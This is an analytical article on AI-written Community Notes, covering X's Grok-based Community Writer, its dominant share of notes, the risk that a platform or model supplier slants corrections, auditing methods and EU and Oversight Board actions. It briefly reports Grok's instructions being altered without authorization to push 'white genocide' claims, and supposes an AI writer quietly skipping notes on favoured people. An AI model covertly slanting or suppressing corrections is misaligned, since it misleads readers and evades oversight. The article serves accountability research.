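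Software that looks for similar raters could also flag more honest volunteers by mistake as AI spreads, because those who rely on the same chatbot could look like a coordinated network.

### What identity checks and random assignment would cost

According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, X told a Canadian parliamentary committee that contributors need a verified phone number and an account in good standing that is at least six months old. X then admits applicants at random each week. These rules slow down anyone who wants to bring in many accounts for a particular event, unless they prepare well in advance.

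X could demand older accounts or accept fewer phone carriers, but Selvam and colleagues warn that this would also exclude legitimate contributors. Checking government documents would be stricter, and might drive away volunteers with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those who correct powerful people. The program's writers already leave sooner than they used to, so turning people away could leave it with too few contributors.

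A platform could also limit new contributors' influence without excluding them. In the model by Goyal and colleagues, newcomers start with a weight of 1, the same as the average rater. Starting them at 0 instead and letting them earn influence would make new accounts of little use to an attacker. But honest newcomers would also have little influence, and notes would take longer to gather enough support.

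Random assignment addresses a different weakness, that raters now choose the notes they rate. If only a random 1% of contributors could rate each note, a group would need about 1,000 accounts to have ten of them assigned to the same note. But nearly everyone who came across the note and wanted to rate it would be unable to, and many undecided notes already have too few ratings. Assigned raters might also know less about the subject than people who chose to rate the note, or might ignore the request.

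X's new safeguard avoids most of this drawback by letting everyone rate and using the solicited ratings only as a check. But solicited raters can still choose whether to respond, and a score based on fewer ratings is less precise. X could use the same comparison to look for suppressed notes. If solicited raters from both sides approved a note that was failing overall, X could solicit more ratings before leaving it hidden. This would use up scarce ratings, but a small group would find it harder to hide a note that most people on both sides find helpful.

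## Can the platform or the supplier of the model capture the result?

By May 2026, AI accounts were writing about half of the notes that X's users saw. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* followed this share from outside the company, but it wasn't clear who ran the most productive accounts. X ran most of them itself, as became clear around the start of October, when Miller and colleagues published their paper on the Community Writer and X released the code. DiResta and two colleagues reported that in September the six accounts using the Community Writer wrote more than 90% of AI-written notes and 55% of all Helpful notes.

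The program's founders did not want Twitter to decide what was misleading, but DiResta and colleagues argue that "X has ended up reclaiming much of that power". SpaceXAI owns X and makes Grok, so it controls the platform, its largest note writer and the model behind that writer. If a platform bought its model from another company, that supplier could slant the notes without the platform knowing.

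### How X's accounts came to dominate

DiResta and colleagues acknowledge that better notes may explain part of this share. But X's accounts also have advantages over outside developers, starting with cost. X runs its own models on its own systems, while an outsider has to pay for every draft. At 20 cents each, roughly what MUSE costs per post, the Community Writer's 240,000 drafts in June would have cost about $48,000.

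X also has better access to evidence. Posts on X are among the sources that notes cite most, because the missing context is often in another post. X's engineers can search those posts for free, but outsiders have to pay for X's data or for Grok. DiResta describes running a bot as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post".

When X's accounts and another AI writer proposed notes on the same post, X's accounts were also first 90% of the time. Part of the reason is that other AI writers mostly work from the slower feeds. In June, according to Miller and colleagues, 64% of their notes came from the Small feed and 31% from the Large one. A writer that starts late has less time to collect ratings, which makes it harder to earn access to the faster feeds.

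The quota does little to limit a single operator, because it applies to each account separately. The Community Writer used several accounts to submit at least 40,000 notes in 28 days, or more than 1,400 a day, while the maximum for one account is 500 a day. Miller and colleagues explain that the team needs more than one account to test new features without disrupting the main system. Other developers may also run several accounts, but each account has to build up its own record.

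These figures show that X is in a strong position to influence which corrections appear. They don't show that it has slanted any.

### X's answer

Miller and colleagues state the program's founding principle as "users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes show on X". They add that the Community Writer follows the same rules as other AI writers and runs separately from the company's internal systems. Anyone may reuse its code, which includes a list of the accounts the team has used.

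The need for raters' approval is a good answer to the fear that X could publish whatever it likes. Only about 9% of the Community Writer's submissions in June led to a Helpful note, so approval is not automatic. A slanted note would also need support from people on both sides, and at least one side would usually have a reason to object.

But raters can only judge notes that someone has proposed. If the Community Writer avoided a subject, raters would have nothing to approve, and X could influence the result without publishing a false note. The risk is greatest on posts that only AI writers cover, which made up 42% of posts with a Helpful note in June.

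Equal rules also don't give everyone an equal chance. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of writers doesn't account for differences in operating costs or in the feeds they use. An outsider with a better method could still lose to X because it can afford fewer attempts.

### Would outsiders notice interference?

X could affect the outcome at every step, but some changes would be much easier to detect than others:

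| Step | What X could change | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing posts | Which signs of doubt put a post in a feed, or which posts the Notable Post Model prefers | AI writers with access could record the feeds and compare them with users' requests |
| Training the writer | The examples and rewards that shape CN Grok | The prompt and the finished notes, but not the full training process |
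| Filtering drafts | How strictly the rejectors treat a subject | The prompts, but not the discarded drafts |
| Deciding | The scoring rule, or which contributors X admits and asks for ratings | The scoring, by running the code on public ratings, but not whether X chose contributors fairly |
| Displaying | How prominent a note is and how far the post spreads | The note's appearance, but not every change in its reach |

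The scoring rule is the part outsiders can check best, because they can recalculate the statuses and compare them with the ones X displays. Mohammadi and colleagues processed four years of this data and released their own dataset and code. Nudo and colleagues measured what would have happened without the ten most active raters. If X secretly changed the formula to protect an ally, the published code would no longer reproduce the displayed results.

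The Community Writer's code offers less protection, even though it is also public. Outsiders can read the prompts, but CN Grok's behavior depends on training that they can't repeat. They also can't confirm that the version running on a given day matches the published one. Even without tampering, a rerun would produce different notes, because a language model's answers vary and the web pages it reads change.

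Bias could also arise without anyone at X intending it. The Notable Post Model uses data on how earlier notes on an author's posts fared, and few notes on posts by Elon Musk, X's owner, have succeeded, so the model could learn to skip his posts. One safeguard is that X turns the model off for the Small feed, which contains the posts with the strongest demand for a note, though the rejectors still apply there.

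To look for such a bias, a researcher could compare how often the Community Writer submits notes on similar posts by different people. Suppose it normally does so for 10% of questioned posts but for only 5% of those by the owner's allies. With 400 posts in each group, that would mean about 40 notes against 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With 50 in each, it would mean about five against two or three, which could easily be chance. Outsiders could therefore detect a broad political slant but might miss special treatment of one person. They would also have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a lack of good sources.

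More than a year after announcing the AI pilot, X disclosed who ran the largest AI writers, which public data had not established. The company deserves some credit for the disclosure, but outsiders depended on X to learn how concentrated authorship was.

### What the other platforms disclose

Nobody could carry out most of these checks on the other platforms:

| Platform | Scoring code | Notes and ratings |
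|---|---|---|
| X | Public | Public, including notes that failed |
| Meta | Not public, though based on X's code | Some published notes, without the ratings |
| TikTok | Not public | No ratings, and no list of Helpful notes when Indicator looked |
| YouTube | Not public | Published notes appear under videos, without the ratings |

Meta promised to release data comparable to X's, but in September 2026 it was still saying that it was working on how best to share information. The company says that contributors, "not Meta", decide what notes to write and how to rate them. But it removes notes that break its rules, and its software gives less prominence to some posts for which people have requested notes if it predicts that the posts will break the rules. Without a record of these actions, outsiders can't tell whether Meta applies them evenly. They can measure some results, such as the low share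 of fact-checked Instagram posts with a note, but they can't determine the cause.

TikTok (2025) reported that nearly 80,000 Americans had qualified to contribute to Footnotes. X's scoring system inspired TikTok's, but the company planned to use its own algorithm, according to Engadget's *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes*. Indicator's *I reviewed 100 of TikTok's Footnotes so you don't have to* found a way to browse proposed notes but no feed of those that raters had approved.

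YouTube controls even more of the process. Quartz reported that, in the pilot, outside evaluators would rate notes to train YouTube's systems. If a platform hires the raters and nobody else can see their ratings, it could change the outcome by changing whom it hires or what it tells them.

X attracts the most detailed criticism partly because it discloses the most. If Meta's own software wrote half of its notes, outsiders could not tell from the data Meta publishes.

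### Dependence on one model and its sources

Grok is involved in nearly every stage on X, from choosing posts to filtering drafts, and raters may also ask it to check the notes. Even the AI writer that Li and Bakker built used Grok to search for evidence.

The same mistake could pass through every stage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. A filter that catches 80% of wrong drafts lets 20 through. If the filter makes the same mistakes as the writer and catches only 20%, it lets 80 through. Using a model from another company would only partly help, because Shi and colleagues found that models from different companies also make many of the same errors.

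A model's owner can also change its answers on purpose. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Its developer, then called xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the replies were out of place. It would have been harder for them to notice if the model had become slightly less likely to correct one side.

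Commercial goals can shape a model too. In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users used Grok to create sexualized images of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the company had removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. This is a reason not to rely on the owner's assurances alone, though a failure with images doesn't show that Grok writes biased notes.

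Switching models would not solve the problem of shared sources, because different models run into the same blocked sites and planted pages. X also controls access to the evidence in its own posts and can raise the price outsiders pay for it.

Other sources may disappear because nobody pays for them. Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, but with less money, according to media reports that the Oversight Board cites. The company plans to end those partnerships in Latin American countries once notes work well there. Politics can also threaten a source. Chris Krebs led CISA when the agency ran its page on voting rumors in 2020. President Trump fired him after that election and later had him investigated, and DiResta sees this as retaliation for that work.

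### What overseers have done

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In December 2023, the European Commission opened a case against X, partly about how well Community Notes counters information manipulation, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. That part of the case was still open in February 2026, according to an update to Werner's 2023 article, *EU Announces Formal Proceedings Against Social Media Giant, X, for Potential Violations*.

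The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading blue checkmarks, the platform's advertising archive and researchers' access to data (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). None of the three breaches concerned notes.

X and Musk have asked an EU court to annul the decision. The US government applied in September 2026 to support them (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine, Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

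The part of the decision on researchers' access to data could help people study notes. In July 2026, the Commission accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop prohibiting them from collecting it automatically. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) also reports that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, found the proposed audit, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The plan covers data access and advertising, so it would not require anyone to inspect the Community Writer.

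A separate investigation of Grok may be more relevant. The European Commission opened it in January 2026 to find out whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Companies must submit such an assessment before they introduce a feature with a critical effect on a platform's risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, and the case was still pending on December 3, 2026. If the Commission decides that X should have included Grok in its risk assessments, X will find it harder to leave out a system that uses Grok to write most of the visible notes.

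The Oversight Board published its opinion on Meta's notes in March 2026. Meta had asked only which countries it should exclude from the program, so the Board did not judge whether notes work in the United States or whether they should replace fact-checkers. It recommended excluding countries in crisis or conflict. It also recommended that, until Meta could show that its safeguards worked, the company exclude countries with repressive governments or a history of large disinformation networks. The Board expects AI to make such networks easier to create and run.

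The Board also asked for substantial public reporting and access for researchers. It had too little data itself to measure how Meta's program performed. Although Meta had asked for the Board's advice, it gave the Board only a confidential set of general figures, such as the number of notes and the average time to agreement, so the Board had to rely mostly on research about X.

In June, Meta responded to this policy advisory opinion in *Community Notes PAO*, saying it would carry out the Board's single formal recommendation "in part". The Board had asked Meta to share its criteria for expansion every six months, with evidence of how it applied them to each country. Meta agreed to provide updates but left their format and content for later discussion. By September, it was testing the program in sixteen Latin American countries, including Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled many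 of its critics. Meta has not begun publishing notes in these countries, so it could still exclude some of them.

### Limiting one operator's share

The simplest remedy would be to apply X's quota to operators instead of accounts. Six accounts under common control would then share one limit of 500 notes a day. X could also cap the share of Helpful notes that any operator writes, but that would leave fewer Helpful notes unless other people wrote more. Suppose X's accounts write 55 of every 100 Helpful notes and everyone else writes 45. If X's accounts could write only a quarter of the total and nobody else wrote more, the total would fall to 60 notes, 15 of them by X. To bring X's share down to a quarter without losing any notes, other people would have to write 165 instead of 45.

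A cap would therefore work best together with help for independent writers. X could give writers with good records free access to posts and earlier access to the faster feeds. It could also make its own accounts wait a few minutes so that others can go first, but the delay would let some false posts spread further. Miller and colleagues plan a forum for comparing AI writing methods, which might help outsiders show that theirs are better, though X would presumably still set the terms.

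Adding operators doesn't guarantee more independence. Ten developers who all used Grok would reduce X's share of authorship but not the reliance on its model. A platform could reserve part of the quota for writers that use other models, and could ask every AI writer to disclose its model. Ensuring that AI writers use different sources would be harder, since they all search much the same web.

### Audits and appeals

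An outside auditor could examine what is missing from the public data. X could give the auditor a random sample of discarded drafts, a record of changes to the models and prompts, and permission to run tests. In one test, the auditor would give the Community Writer pairs of posts that make the same false claim about the same subject but come from different people, such as Musk and a business rival. Several hundred pairs could reveal a difference in treatment that would be hard to find among real posts. The auditor would need to choose the tests without warning X, and X should not be able to stop publication of the results.

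Such audits happen after the fact, so people also need a way to challenge individual outcomes. On X and Meta, the author of a post can already ask for another review of a note. Meta keeps the note up while different contributors review it, and removes it if they agree that it isn't helpful. YouTube's *Write notes on videos* describes how viewers can send feedback if they think a note is wrong, but doesn't promise a new decision.

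These procedures cover only notes that the public can already see, so they don't help someone who thinks a correction is missing. A missing correction is also the kind of error that a platform's own AI writer could most easily cause. A platform could let users appeal when many people have requested a note on a post and none has appeared. Reviewers from outside the company could then find out whether nobody had written a note, the software had discarded the drafts or the raters had disagreed. In the first two cases, the platform could ask an independent writer to propose a note.

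If raters had disagreed, only someone with the authority to overrule them could have gotten the correction shown. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network suggested something similar in a comment to the Oversight Board. It proposed a "fast lane" in which certified fact-checkers' notes might appear automatically or their votes might count for more. This could have shown readers a correct note on the Los Angeles vote count. But many people would distrust whoever certified the fact-checkers, which is the objection that led platforms to turn to volunteers.
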